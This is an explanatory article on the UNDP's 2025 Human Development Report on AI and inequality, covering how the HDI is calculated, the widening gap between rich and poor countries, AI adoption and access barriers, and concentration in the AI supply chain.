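# AI and Inequality in the 2025 Human Development Report

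## The report and the widening gap between rich and poor countries

The Human Development Report is a regular survey of health, education and living standards around the world. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990. Each edition pairs country statistics with a theme. The 2025 edition, UNDP's *A matter of choice* (2025), came out in May and is about artificial intelligence (AI). It examines whether AI will narrow or widen the differences in how well people live, both between and within countries, and concludes that this depends on how people, firms and governments use the technology.

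Pedro Conceição, who heads the Human Development Report Office, directed the report and was its lead author. The office is part of UNDP but has editorial independence. According to a disclaimer at the front, the report's findings and recommendations "do not represent the official position of the UNDP" or of the member states on its board. The recommendations are therefore a research office's advice, which no government has agreed to follow. Former Costa Rican president Laura Chinchilla and economist Michael Spence co-chaired a group of outside academics and officials who advised on the framing. The governments of Japan, South Korea and Portugal contributed money.

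### How the index works

The Office measures inequality between countries mainly with the Human Development Index (HDI), a country score from 0 to 1 that combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. The calculation, which the Office explains in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), has two steps. The first places each indicator on a scale between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum:

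index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Life expectancy is measured on a scale from 20 to 85 years. Schooling has two parts: the years of school a child starting today can expect (0 to 18) and the average years completed by adults aged 25 and over (0 to 15). The education index is the simple average of the two. Income is gross national income per person, adjusted for price differences between countries, on a scale from $100 to $75,000. The Office takes logarithms of the income figures first, because an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one.

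The second step is a geometric mean of the three indices:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Because the formula multiplies the three numbers, one very low score lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. The Office's worked example is Benin, a low-HDI country in West Africa. The figures for Japan come from applying the same steps to the country tables in UNDP's *A matter of choice* (2025).

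| 2023 | Benin | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 60.8 years | 84.7 years |
| Health index | 0.628 | 0.995 |
| Schooling, expected / completed | 10.4 / 3.2 years | 15.5 / 12.7 years |
| Education index | 0.396 | 0.854 |
| Income per person | $3,806 | $47,775 |
| Income index | 0.550 | 0.932 |
| **HDI** | **0.515** | **0.925** |

If AI made the richest countries much richer, the HDI gap between them and the poorest would hardly change, because the HDI's income index uses the logarithm of income and stops rising at $75,000 per person. Nine countries were above that level in 2023. Below it, any doubling of income adds about 0.105 to a country's income index. Japan's income per person is more than twelve times Benin's, but its income index is only 1.7 times as high.

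The Office sorts countries into four groups by fixed thresholds, which it has kept since 2014.

| HDI group | Threshold | Countries | HDI, 2023 | Inequality-adjusted HDI, 2023 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.800 and above | 74 | 0.914 | 0.821 | 10.2% |
| High | 0.700–0.799 | 50 | 0.777 | 0.640 | 17.6% |
| Medium | 0.550–0.699 | 43 | 0.656 | 0.457 | 30.3% |
| Low | below 0.550 | 26 | 0.515 | 0.336 | 34.8% |

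The last two columns deal with inequality within countries. The ordinary HDI measures only inequality between countries. It uses national averages, so a country where a small elite holds most of the income can score the same as one where people share it evenly. To account for inequality within countries, the Office calculates an inequality-adjusted HDI, which reduces each of the three indices according to how unevenly people share the good it measures. The reduction is one minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the ordinary mean. For example, two people with incomes of $10,000 and $40,000 have an ordinary mean of $25,000 and a geometric mean of $20,000, so the reduction is 20 percent. If their incomes were equal, it would be zero.

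Adjusting the HDI for inequality changes the ranking even among rich countries. The United States has an HDI of 0.938 and Slovenia 0.931, but after the adjustment Slovenia leads by 0.885 to 0.832, largely because its incomes are more equal. The gap between the top and bottom groups also grows, from 0.399 on the ordinary index to 0.485 on the adjusted one. Poor countries generally also have the most unequal distributions of health, schooling and income.

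The adjusted index cannot show whether the same people lose out on health, schooling and income, because its data on the three come from separate sources. The country tables give the index only for 2023, so they cannot show whether inequality within countries has been growing.

### The gap since 1990

For three decades the distance between the very high and low groups shrank. Then, in the finding that frames everything UNDP's team go on to write about AI, it widened four years running. Subtracting one group's score from the other's in the trend tables gives these values:

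| Year | Very high HDI group | Low HDI group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.797 | 0.346 | 0.451 |
| 2000 | 0.838 | 0.393 | 0.445 |
| 2010 | 0.879 | 0.467 | 0.412 |
| 2015 | 0.898 | 0.491 | 0.407 |
| 2020 | 0.901 | 0.507 | 0.394 |
| 2021 | 0.903 | 0.507 | 0.396 |
| 2022 | 0.908 | 0.512 | 0.396 |
| 2023 | 0.914 | 0.515 | 0.399 |

The fourth year of widening is 2024, for which the Office had only a projection. Rounding hides any change between 2021 and 2022.

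The gap has clearly begun to widen, but only slightly. It fell by 0.057 between 1990 and 2020 and rose by 0.005 over the next three years, reversing less than a tenth of the earlier progress. Some of the increase was probably rich countries recovering ground lost in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, since the very high-HDI group had gained only 0.003 between 2015 and 2020. Low-HDI countries had no comparable rebound; their score did not change between 2020 and 2021.

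The Office also appears to have grouped countries by their latest score and traced the same countries backwards, since the very high group's 1990 score is below the group's own threshold of 0.800. Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, rose from 0.547 in 2020 to 0.560 in 2023 and now counts as medium, so its gains do not raise the low group's average. Including Nigeria in the low group would make the widening a little smaller.

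Progress has also slowed for the world as a whole. The report projected that the global HDI would rise in 2024 by about 22 percent of its average annual change since 1990, excluding 2020–2022. One reason is that life expectancy has been growing more slowly, by 0.130 years annually in 2023–2024 compared with 0.267 between 1990 and 2019.

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), published on 1 December 2026, showed worse figures than the previous edition. The global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 in a typical year before 2020. At that pace the world average would reach the very high threshold around 2060, whereas the Office had once expected it around 2030. In 2025 the team had calculated that the trend of 2021–2024 would delay the milestone by only three years, to 2033, while the slower pace of 2023–2024 could delay it by three decades. Nearly all the difference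 comes from which years one extends into the future, so the 2060 date illustrates how slow recent progress has been but is a weak forecast.

In 2026, UNDP led with a different comparison of the gap, putting the projected HDI shortfall of the least developed countries, a UN list of the poorest, at about 2.5 times that of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich. This is consistent with continued widening but does not add a new year to the table above, and UNDP warns against comparing HDI values from different editions because statistical agencies keep revising the underlying data. UNDP's announcement, *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*, adds that the number of people in multidimensional poverty (deprived in several ways at once, such as schooling, nutrition and housing) has risen for the first time since measurement began in 2010. UNDP blames conflict,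 food insecurity and climate volatility for weakening countries' ability to recover, and does not list AI among the causes. The 2026 edition is about people's relationship with nature, and UNDP describes it as the last of a trilogy on uncertainty, with the AI report as the second.

### The triple squeeze

Many countries escaped mass poverty by building factories, moving farm workers into them, and selling the output to richer countries, where demand was far greater than at home. Conceição's team argue that this route is becoming harder to follow because of three pressures, which they call a "triple squeeze".

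- **External finance is scarce.** Factories need electricity, roads and ports, and a poor country rarely has the savings to build them alone. This pressure has grown since the report came out: as Shalal (2026), in *UN report shows historic low in progress on human development*, reported for Reuters, UNDP's head Alexander De Croo said that donors had cut official aid to poor countries by nearly a third in two years.
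- **Manufacturing offers fewer openings.** Part of the reason is automation, the use of machines to do tasks in place of workers. Cheap labour is a poorer country's main attraction to a manufacturer, and it counts for less when a factory needs few people.
- **Trade tensions limit exports.** When large economies raise barriers, a newcomer has fewer places to sell.

These pressures reinforce one another. A country that cannot export earns less foreign currency, so it has less to replace missing aid. The argument is plausible, but the report's overview covers it in a single sentence, which relies on work by the economists Dani Rodrik and Joseph Stiglitz and does not estimate how much each pressure contributes.

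Automation is the only part of this account that involves technology, and the evidence does not support blaming AI for the widening of the gap since 2020. The gap began to grow before ChatGPT reached the public in late 2022, and the series of actual values ends a year later. Several of the countries that held back the low group, including Sudan, Afghanistan and South Sudan, score lower now than in 2020 for reasons related to war and political collapse. The index is also slow to react because its measure of completed schooling covers every adult over 25, so even a dramatic change in classrooms today would take years to show up. The 2025 Human Development Report does not claim that AI has affected the gap either, and calls AI a "development wildcard".

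### Why the authors decline to predict

The 2025 Human Development Report does not forecast how AI will affect inequality. UNDP's team calls trying to predict what will happen "self-defeating" because it treats technology as though it developed apart from the people who build and use it. In the summary published with the report, UNDP (2025) calls such attempts vain and asks which choices would open new paths for all countries.

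The 2025 Human Development Report's claims about inequality are conditional. If firms and governments treat AI as a more powerful version of earlier automation, workers lose further ground to machines and the pressure on poor countries grows. If they use it to extend what workers can do, AI could create new roles and industries and help lower-HDI countries move into more advanced production. According to the report, the outcome depends largely on what access a society has to AI and on how its people view and use it. Earlier waves of innovation made people healthier and richer but also redrew inequalities. Citing the economists Daron Acemoğlu and Simon Johnson, the report attributes these effects mostly to decisions and institutions, and little to the technology itself.

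The 2025 Human Development Report recommends building a "complementarity economy", in which policy favours AI that works with people over AI that replaces them. It also recommends steering innovation so that opportunity for people is part of AI's design, and investing in the education and health that people need to use AI.

The thesis that AI's effect on the gap depends on people's choices is hard to prove wrong, because any change in the gap can be attributed to good or bad choices. It also doesn't specify who makes those choices, which matters a good deal when a handful of firms and governments make most of them. The steps between the choices and their effect on the gap are easier to check, starting with whether people in low-HDI countries have access to AI at all.

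## Who can use AI: electricity, internet access and skills

To use an AI chatbot, a person has to get online, which takes electricity, a device and data they can afford. They also need the skills to ask a useful question and judge the answer, and a tool that works in their language and on their phone. A person can have some of these and lack others. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 85 percent of people live within range of a mobile broadband signal but only 37 percent use the internet, as Björkegren, Choi and colleagues note in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), a study of schoolteachers in Sierra Leone.

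### The UNDP survey

For the 2025 Human Development Report, UNDP ran a survey on how many people already use AI and how many expect to. Between November 2024 and January 2025, pollsters questioned more than 21,000 people in 21 countries and 36 languages. They phoned people at random in most countries and polled online in two. The 21 countries represent 63 percent of the world's population.

The pollsters asked whether people had interacted with AI in the past 30 days through learning apps, health services or work software. They also asked how likely people were to use an AI tool in the next 12 months for education and training, medical advice or work. UNDP's team averaged the answers across the three purposes and pooled the countries by HDI group, combining the low and medium groups.

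Between 14 and 24 percent of respondents, depending on the group, had recently used AI in these ways. But about two-thirds of respondents in low, medium and high HDI countries expected to use AI within a year, compared with 46 percent in very high HDI countries.

The survey probably overstates use in poor countries, because a phone poll misses everyone without a phone. Pooling low and medium HDI countries also hides how much people in the poorest countries use AI. However, averaging use across three purposes gives a lower figure than counting everyone who had used AI for at least one of them. The answers about future use deserve the most caution, because people can easily say they will probably try something next year and then not do it.

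### Adoption a year later

That year has passed, and the closest check on those expectations is Microsoft's estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft's researchers take anonymised usage data from the company's own platforms and scale them up to each country's population. Coverage is weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

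The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). "Global North" and "Global South" roughly separate richer from poorer countries but do not match the HDI groups.

| Share of working-age people using generative AI | Global North | Global South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points |
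| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points |

Use in the South is far below two-thirds. Some of the difference comes from the methods, since UNDP's question also covered AI inside health and learning apps. But the two measures started fairly close together, at about 20 percent in the survey and about 15 percent worldwide in Microsoft's estimate for the first half of 2025. Microsoft's worldwide figure then rose by less than 3 points, whereas respondents outside the very high HDI group had expected a rise of more than 40 points. The survey was far too optimistic as a forecast, but it is better evidence that people in poorer countries want to use AI, which suggests that something other than lack of interest is limiting their use.

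Averages for the whole South also hide big differences in AI use between countries. South Africa reached 23.1 percent in early 2026, IT-Online reported. *The Next Great Divergence*, a December 2025 UNDP report on AI and inequality between countries, found that use is still close to 5 percent in many low-income countries, while two in three people use AI in some high-income economies.

### Why most users can live in poorer countries

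The 2025 Human Development Report cites a 2024 study of web traffic by Liu and Wang as evidence that AI spreads quickly to poorer countries. Just after ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, more than 90 percent of its web traffic came from high-income countries, but by mid-2023 most came from middle-income countries. Björkegren and colleagues use the same study to compare chatbots with search engines. Low- and lower-middle-income countries together produce about 15 percent of search-engine traffic but about 25 percent of chatbot traffic, so by this measure chatbot use is less concentrated in richer countries.

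However, a country's share of traffic depends on how many people live there as well as on how much each of them uses AI. Microsoft's figures show how far apart the two can be. The worldwide rate for early 2026 was 17.8 percent, according to Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026). Rates of 27.5 and 15.4 percent average out to 17.8 only if about a fifth of the world's working-age people live in the North. The rest is arithmetic:

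| Out of every 1,000 working-age people in the world | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| People living there | 198 | 802 |
| Share who use AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| AI users | 54 | 124 |
| Share of all AI users | 31% | 69% |

The South therefore has more than two-thirds of the users, although a person there is only a little over half as likely to use AI as a person in the North. This agrees with UNDP's own estimate that nearly 70 percent of the world's 1.2 billion AI users live in developing countries. The South's larger population affects the ChatGPT figures in the same way. If North and South each produced half of the visits, the average person in the North would still make four times as many as the average person in the South.

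So AI has spread widely but unevenly. Low-income countries are the easiest to overlook in these totals because the "middle-income" group contains several very large countries, including India.

### Getting online

The 2025 Human Development Report argues that AI has an advantage over electricity and the internet, because using it "does not require additional physical infrastructure" once people are online. That is true for the user, who can reach a chatbot on a phone that can send messages, without a new cable to the house.

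Nearly four billion people, about half the world, lack the electricity, internet connection or device they would need to use AI, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. UNDP concedes that people who cannot get online "face an even bigger disadvantage" than before. For example, if farmers with phones can get tailored advice on pests and weather, farmers without phones have to compete with better-informed neighbours.

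The obstacle is often money. Judging by the figures for Sub-Saharan Africa, nearly half the population lives within range of a broadband signal but stays offline, and extra phone masts would do little for them. Björkegren and colleagues report a survey of African internet users in which 77 percent said something limits their use. Two-thirds of that 77 percent named the cost of data, while 11 percent gave network performance or availability as the main problem. The survey did not ask people who are offline, and they may face other barriers.

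Lack of electricity is a separate problem, and it is severe in schools. In 2020, only 34 percent of Sierra Leone's secondary schools had electricity and 8 percent had internet access. For primary schools, the figures were 6 percent and 1 percent.

Connecting a village to electricity does not guarantee much on its own either. The 2025 Human Development Report acknowledges that many field experiments with rural electrification found no substantial short-term benefits, and that power helps more when people have a productive use for it. The report suggests that AI could be such a use. This is reasonable, but the experiments it cites did not consider AI.

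### Having the skills

Only 6 percent of young people in Sub-Saharan Africa reach a global standard of basic skills in mathematics and science, compared with 10 percent in South Asia and 35 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean. About 4 percent of children in low HDI countries reach it, compared with 67 percent in very high HDI countries. The HDI does not capture most of these differences because its education index measures years of schooling, not what children learn.

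It is unclear how much weak schooling matters for using AI. A chatbot accepts ordinary language and can explain something again in simpler words, so a beginner needs less skill to use one than to use a search engine or a spreadsheet. But someone who struggles with arithmetic is less likely to notice when a chatbot gets a sum wrong.

In an experiment in Kenya by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, which UNDP cites, advice from an AI chatbot widened the earnings gap between small-business owners who had the same access to it. Owners whose businesses were already doing well earned 15 percent more than similar owners without the advice, while those who were doing badly earned 8 percent less. The weaker businesses had poor prospects, and the chatbot failed to tell their owners to scale back or close.

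Conceição's team also use test data from 15-year-olds in 52 countries. Students with weak critical thinking skills were more than three times as likely as those with strong skills to trust or distrust nearly everything they read online. The team had no direct measure of critical thinking and used scores in mathematics, reading and science instead, which weakens this evidence.

### A chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone

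Björkegren and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what happens when a tool suits its users. They studied a chatbot that teachers could message on WhatsApp, an app that 91 percent of the teachers they surveyed already used every day. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date, and was instructed to use short, simple language and to assume a classroom with few resources. The teachers had between one and several hours of training. Over 17 months, 469 teachers and head teachers sent 40,350 queries, most of them requests for facts or explanations.

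The researchers then put a random sample of the same questions to the local version of Google, imitating a common cheap phone with an internet address in Freetown, the capital. The main results were:

| | Chatbot answer | Web page from search |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | 0.8 KB | 2,499 KB |
| Cost per thousand, 2024 | $0.30 | $2.41 |
| Share rated as containing inaccurate information | 10% | 31% |

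Only about 2 percent of the search results came from Sierra Leonean websites. The team recruited 25 teachers from around the world to rate the answers without knowing which came from the chatbot.

UNDP cites the cost saving as a sign that AI can help to close gaps in skills. Although the saving is large in percentage terms, it amounts to very little money. The average teacher sent about eight queries a month, and loading one web page for each would have cost around two cents. Convenience probably mattered more, since 85 percent of teachers said they chose the chatbot over search because it gave a useful answer right away.

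Of the 30 cents for a thousand chatbot answers, less than a tenth of a cent pays for downloading them at Sierra Leone's data prices. Nearly all the rest pays for running the model, which the teachers did not have to pay for. The project limited the chatbot to questions about education partly to stay within its budget. A ministry that wanted to offer the same service nationally would have to cover that cost, though the price has been falling fast, from $30.70 per thousand answers in early 2022.

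The accuracy comparison somewhat favours the chatbot, because raters judged single search results picked at random from the top five, whereas a real searcher would choose among several. Use also fell, from about 70 percent of teachers in their first month to roughly 25 percent by the seventeenth, and these figures exclude teachers who never sent a question after the training day. The researchers did not test whether pupils learned more.

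Language may limit how widely the result applies. Almost all the surveyed teachers spoke English as a main language at home, and chatbots work best in English. Microsoft found that, even after allowing for income and internet access, fewer people use AI in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text. Better models can change this. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia, where South Korea, Thailand and Japan saw the largest rises, to improved performance in Asian languages.

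### Gaps within countries

The same barriers also divide people within countries. In the UNDP survey, men were more likely than women to use AI for work at every level of education, and people with more schooling used it more in every HDI group. Women in South Asia are up to 40 percent less likely than men to own a smartphone, according to UNDP. Giving women access helps but does not close the gap. UNDP cites research by Otis, Delecourt and colleagues in which deep differences between men and women persisted even after access improved.

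Older people use the internet very little, especially in countries with a lower HDI. At work, younger and less experienced employees have adopted AI faster.

AI can help people with disabilities by captioning conversations as they happen, describing pictures or turning sign language into speech. But people with disabilities use the internet less than other people, so many who would benefit are offline. Even for those who have it, good software is not always enough. Relate, a free Google app, helps people whose speech is hard to understand talk with strangers, but it adds pauses and changes the flow of a conversation, so it works only if the other person is willing to wait.

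### The remedy: "investing in capabilities that count"

UNDP proposes spending on what people need to use AI, starting with connectivity. The aim is what UN agencies call universal and meaningful connectivity, which means everyone has a connection fast, reliable and cheap enough to be useful. This is a stricter standard than network coverage alone.

AI services often depend on digital public infrastructure, the shared national systems that let people prove who they are online, send money and share records safely. In India, for example, AI tools help farmers claim insurance and subsidies in their own languages, which is possible only because the tools can draw on several sets of government data. AI can also improve these systems. Many farm and manual workers have worn fingerprints that scanners cannot read, and AI makes it easier to identify them in other ways. The 2025 Human Development Report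 acknowledges that research is still limited on whether AI makes this infrastructure work better, or the reverse.

The 2025 Human Development Report recommends that governments use AI in schools to extend teaching methods that already work. The best known is "teaching at the right level", which groups children by what they know instead of by age. Along with structured lesson plans, it brings benefits worth 65 times its cost when low- and middle-income countries use it widely. AI tutoring of this kind has improved results in Ghana and Nigeria. Hardware alone has a much worse record. Giving children laptops to use at home in Costa Rica and Peru had no notable effect on their school results.

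The figure of 65 is a return on teaching methods. Much of the evidence for cheap technology in poor schools predates chatbots. Randomised trials in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda found that tutoring by ordinary phone call works at scale. A ministry with little money could start with phone tutoring, which doesn't require broadband.

UNDP recommends AI for clinics where expertise is scarce, for instance to read scans so that low-income countries can offer cancer screening. It also insists that people with medical knowledge check what the AI produces, but a clinic that lacks a specialist may also lack anyone able to do this. UNDP proposes training community health workers, which would help with simpler cases but add to the wage bill.

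A country short of electricity and money would have to pay for most of this long list while donors are cutting aid. The 2025 Human Development Report suggests raising more tax, using AI to help officials spot fraud and evasion, and spending the money on education, skills and digital infrastructure. That could work for a middle-income country with computerised tax records, but a poorer one would need some of the digital systems in place before it could raise the money to build them. The report also warns that institutions with few resources are the most likely to buy questionable AI products, which could waste what money they have.

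### UNDP's warning of a "Next Great Divergence"

Seven months after the Human Development Report, UNDP's Asia-Pacific bureau published a more pessimistic assessment. Its principal author was Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics (LSE), according to LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025). The assessment's title refers to the Great Divergence of two centuries ago, when much of the world fell behind economically during the Industrial Revolution.

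*The Next Great Divergence* argues that countries with good connectivity, skilled people, computing power and sound regulation will adopt AI sooner and gain more from it. Countries without these will gain less and be more vulnerable to job losses, misinformation and the indirect effects of AI's demand for energy and water. This combination could reverse decades in which poorer countries were catching up with richer ones.

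Conceição's team had refused to predict which way inequality would go, but the bureau's chief economist, Philip Schellekens, told reporters that "AI is heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries", according to Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025). The written report is more careful and describes divergence as possible but "not inevitable". It recommends much the same investments in connectivity and skills as the Human Development Report.

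It also describes what countries in the region have already done. Mongolian lenders have used AI credit scoring to make more than $70 million in small loans to nearly 4,000 businesses, and digital tools in Viet Nam give about 39 million farmers up-to-date data. These figures show that AI can reach people outside rich countries, but they count loans and users and do not measure how much better off anyone is.

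The adoption data partly support the warning. Between late 2025 and early 2026, the gap in AI use between North and South grew by 1.5 percentage points. People in the North were 1.75 times as likely as people in the South to use AI at the start of that period and 1.79 times as likely at the end, so the relative gap grew only slightly. Two measurements a few months apart cannot establish a trend, and they cover only who uses AI. How much a country gains also depends on what its people use AI for and who owns the systems they rely on.

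## Who makes AI: chips, data, talent and money

Most people who use AI live in poorer countries, but a small number of firms, most of them American or Chinese, own most of the chips, data centres and models it runs on. Someone in Benin can get good answers from a chatbot without any influence over what it costs or which languages it handles well. The 2025 Human Development Report treats this as an inequality in its own right and devotes a chapter to it.

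### "Power to" and "power over"

The chapter separates two effects of AI. "Power to" is what AI lets people do, such as getting expert advice they could not afford before. "Power over" is the ability to affect other people's prospects, change the options open to them or influence what they believe and want. A farmer who asks a chatbot about pests gains "power to", while the company that trained it gains some "power over" the farmer.

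Some "power over" is harmless. UNDP proposes three tests of whether the stakes are high:

- **Concentration** is how few people hold power over how many. A specialist tool in one industry matters less than the ranking algorithm of a platform with billions of users.
- **Degree** is how strongly the power affects someone's property, freedom or life. One example is a contract that automatically locks a borrower out of a car after a missed payment. Small effects on a great many people also count, for instance when algorithms shape political debate.
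- **Scope** is how many parts of a person's life the power reaches.

UNDP's main example is the recommender systems that choose what people see online. Social media alone has 5.24 billion users, and recommendations affect what people buy, which news they read and whom they date.

The tests have no thresholds, so two governments could apply them to the same company and disagree. They are most useful for deciding what to examine more closely. Once the stakes are high, UNDP wants people to ask who holds the power, how they use it and what it achieves.

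### Five layers, unevenly concentrated

For the last of these questions, UNDP relies on Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), two economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. Their paper, *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, divides the industry into five layers. The table combines their account with the market shares UNDP published.

| Layer | Who leads | What holds rivals back |
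|---|---|---|
| Hardware, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) | Nvidia, with 92% of data-centre GPU revenue in 2023 | Nvidia's early start, and CUDA, its software for programming the chips |
| Cloud computing, which rents out computing power | Amazon 31%, Microsoft 25%, Google 11% of revenue in early 2024 | Building costs, and fees for moving data to a competitor |
| Training data | No single leader, but large firms are gaining | Private data from email, maps and social media |
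| Foundation models, on which others build applications | A handful of firms, among more than 300 models | The cost of computing power |
| Applications | ChatGPT, with 87% of chatbot visits | Users' habits |

The application figure is the least reliable. Gambacorta and Shreeti give ChatGPT 60 percent of the market in 2024, so the share evidently depends on what one counts.

UNDP's chart presents chips and cloud computing as concentrated markets, but they differ greatly. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

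HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In chips, Nvidia's share alone contributes 92² = 8,464. The scores below are ranges because UNDP's chart groups some firms as "others", which could be many tiny companies or a few larger ones.

| Market | Shares used | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
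|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre GPUs, 2023 | 92, 3, others 5 | 8,473–8,498 | 1.2 |
| Cloud, early 2024 | 31, 25, 11, others 33 | 1,707–2,070 | 5 to 6 |
| Cloud, third quarter of 2026 | 26, 19, 16 and smaller firms | about 1,360 | 7 |

The chip market was close to a monopoly, while cloud customers could choose among several large sellers. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports the newest cloud shares, as estimated by Synergy Research Group. Some of the fall since 2024 is probably due to an accounting change. *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (Synergy Research Group, 2024) explains that the firm had moved part of Microsoft's revenue into another category, which lowered Microsoft's share. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* puts the top three firms' combined share at 61 percent in late 2023, 63 percent in late 2025, and 61 percent again a year later. The real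 change is that Google has been catching up with Amazon.

Nvidia also has stronger competition than in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia's chips provide just over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, or compute, and that Google's and Amazon's own chips provide much of the rest. This share is not directly comparable with the 92 percent of GPU revenue, which leaves out other types of chips. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) finds that the computing power of newly shipped Google chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

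More competition in chips has not spread control of AI more widely, because Nvidia's main challengers already own the major cloud services. According to Epoch AI, Google held more compute than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of its own chips. Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) control about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. Epoch AI adds that many AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, get almost all their compute from these five.

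Gambacorta and Shreeti describe how such positions reinforce each other. A firm with its own cloud and data can build better models, which attract users, who produce more data for the next model. Large technology companies also supplied 33 percent of the capital that AI firms raised in 2023. Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains* reports that a BIS follow-up in February 2026 found large US firms in every layer. The HHI does not capture this national concentration because it counts Amazon, Microsoft and Google as rivals, while a government worried about depending on the United States would see three suppliers from one country.

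### Which countries build AI

UNDP compares countries using four published rankings of how ready they are to develop or use AI. Rich countries lead all four. The Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks India fourth of 36 countries, and India is the only lower-middle-income country it assesses. The Government AI Readiness Index shows poorer countries improving in governance and data strategy. Such rankings combine many indicators, so a country can rise by publishing a strategy even if it trains no models.

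More direct measures show a larger gap. Organisations in the United States have produced most of today's large AI models, followed by those in China and the United Kingdom. UNDP's chart covers $97.3 billion in notable AI investment for 2024, of which $70.2 billion, or 72 percent, went to the United States. The United States also had about half the world's data centres in March 2024. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 China had only three of the 60 or so largest AI sites in operation or under construction. Together, these 60 or so sites account for only 27 percent of deployed AI compute, so the count is weak evidence about smaller facilities. Within countries, private firms have overtaken the state, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies own most of the world's AI supercomputers.

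Talent is the input in which a poorer country, India, does best, though India has trouble keeping it. LinkedIn members' self-reported skills suggest that workers in India are more likely to have AI skills than workers in the same occupations anywhere else on UNDP's chart. Yet India had the largest net outflow of people with AI skills in 2023, relative to its LinkedIn membership. It now keeps about 20 percent of its AI researchers, up from almost none in 2019, while China keeps 47 percent, up from 29 percent. The United States attracts 60 percent of the researchers in roughly the top 2 percent.

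UNDP concludes from the migration data that high-income countries gained AI talent while low- and middle-income countries lost it. The chart includes no low-income countries, so it supports the claim about losses only for middle-income ones. It also ranks Israel, a high-income country, next to last. A better indication of conditions in poor countries is that only 5 percent of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need for complex work. Those who leave may be looking for usable equipment as well as higher pay.

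Universities and governments in rich countries face a similar loss of AI talent to industry. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022.

### Whose data, and whose answers

Companies train generative AI on material that is around 90 percent English. This can affect an answer even when the user writes in another language. Some systems translate the question into English and then translate the answer back. Others handle several languages directly but still seem to represent words closest to their English meanings. In one experiment that UNDP cites, multilingual models asked to express emotions gave the responses one would expect from an American.

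UNDP cites Atari and colleagues (2025), who compared ChatGPT's answers with those of people in 65 countries and found them closest to the answers of people in very high HDI countries. The finding concerns the version of ChatGPT they tested, whose underlying model OpenAI has since replaced. It also doesn't establish why the answers were similar, and UNDP concedes that nobody can trace a model's output directly to its training data. The language of the question may also matter. Another study found that ChatGPT assessed a culture's values more accurately in that culture's own language than in English.

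More data from poorer countries would help only if the people who supply it keep some control over it. UNDP's example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that collects recordings through its own app to train speech and language tools. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a broadcaster in the far north of the country builds Māori speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Māori has almost no commercial market, so a large company has little reason to do this work.

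### What open models change

UNDP does not regard the concentration as permanent. It describes the market for the most advanced models as fluid, with dozens of competing laboratories. It notes that several of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. UNDP also warns that open models may be easier to misuse, and that one model could quickly come to dominate the market if it pulled far ahead of the others.

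By late 2026 this had not happened. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of each major open model on a combined index of benchmarks and looked back to the day a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026 the results were:

| Model | Score | Days behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed, United States) | 368 | – |
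| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open, China) | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo (open, United States) | 323 | 177 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Several earlier open models were two to six months behind when they came out, so the lag at release has stayed fairly stable.

Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a larger gap in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* reports four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. None of these comparisons include the models that companies keep private.

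For most uses in a poor country, being a few months behind hardly matters. The chatbot that helped teachers in Sierra Leone ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which today's open models far surpass. Finding computers to run these models on is a harder problem.

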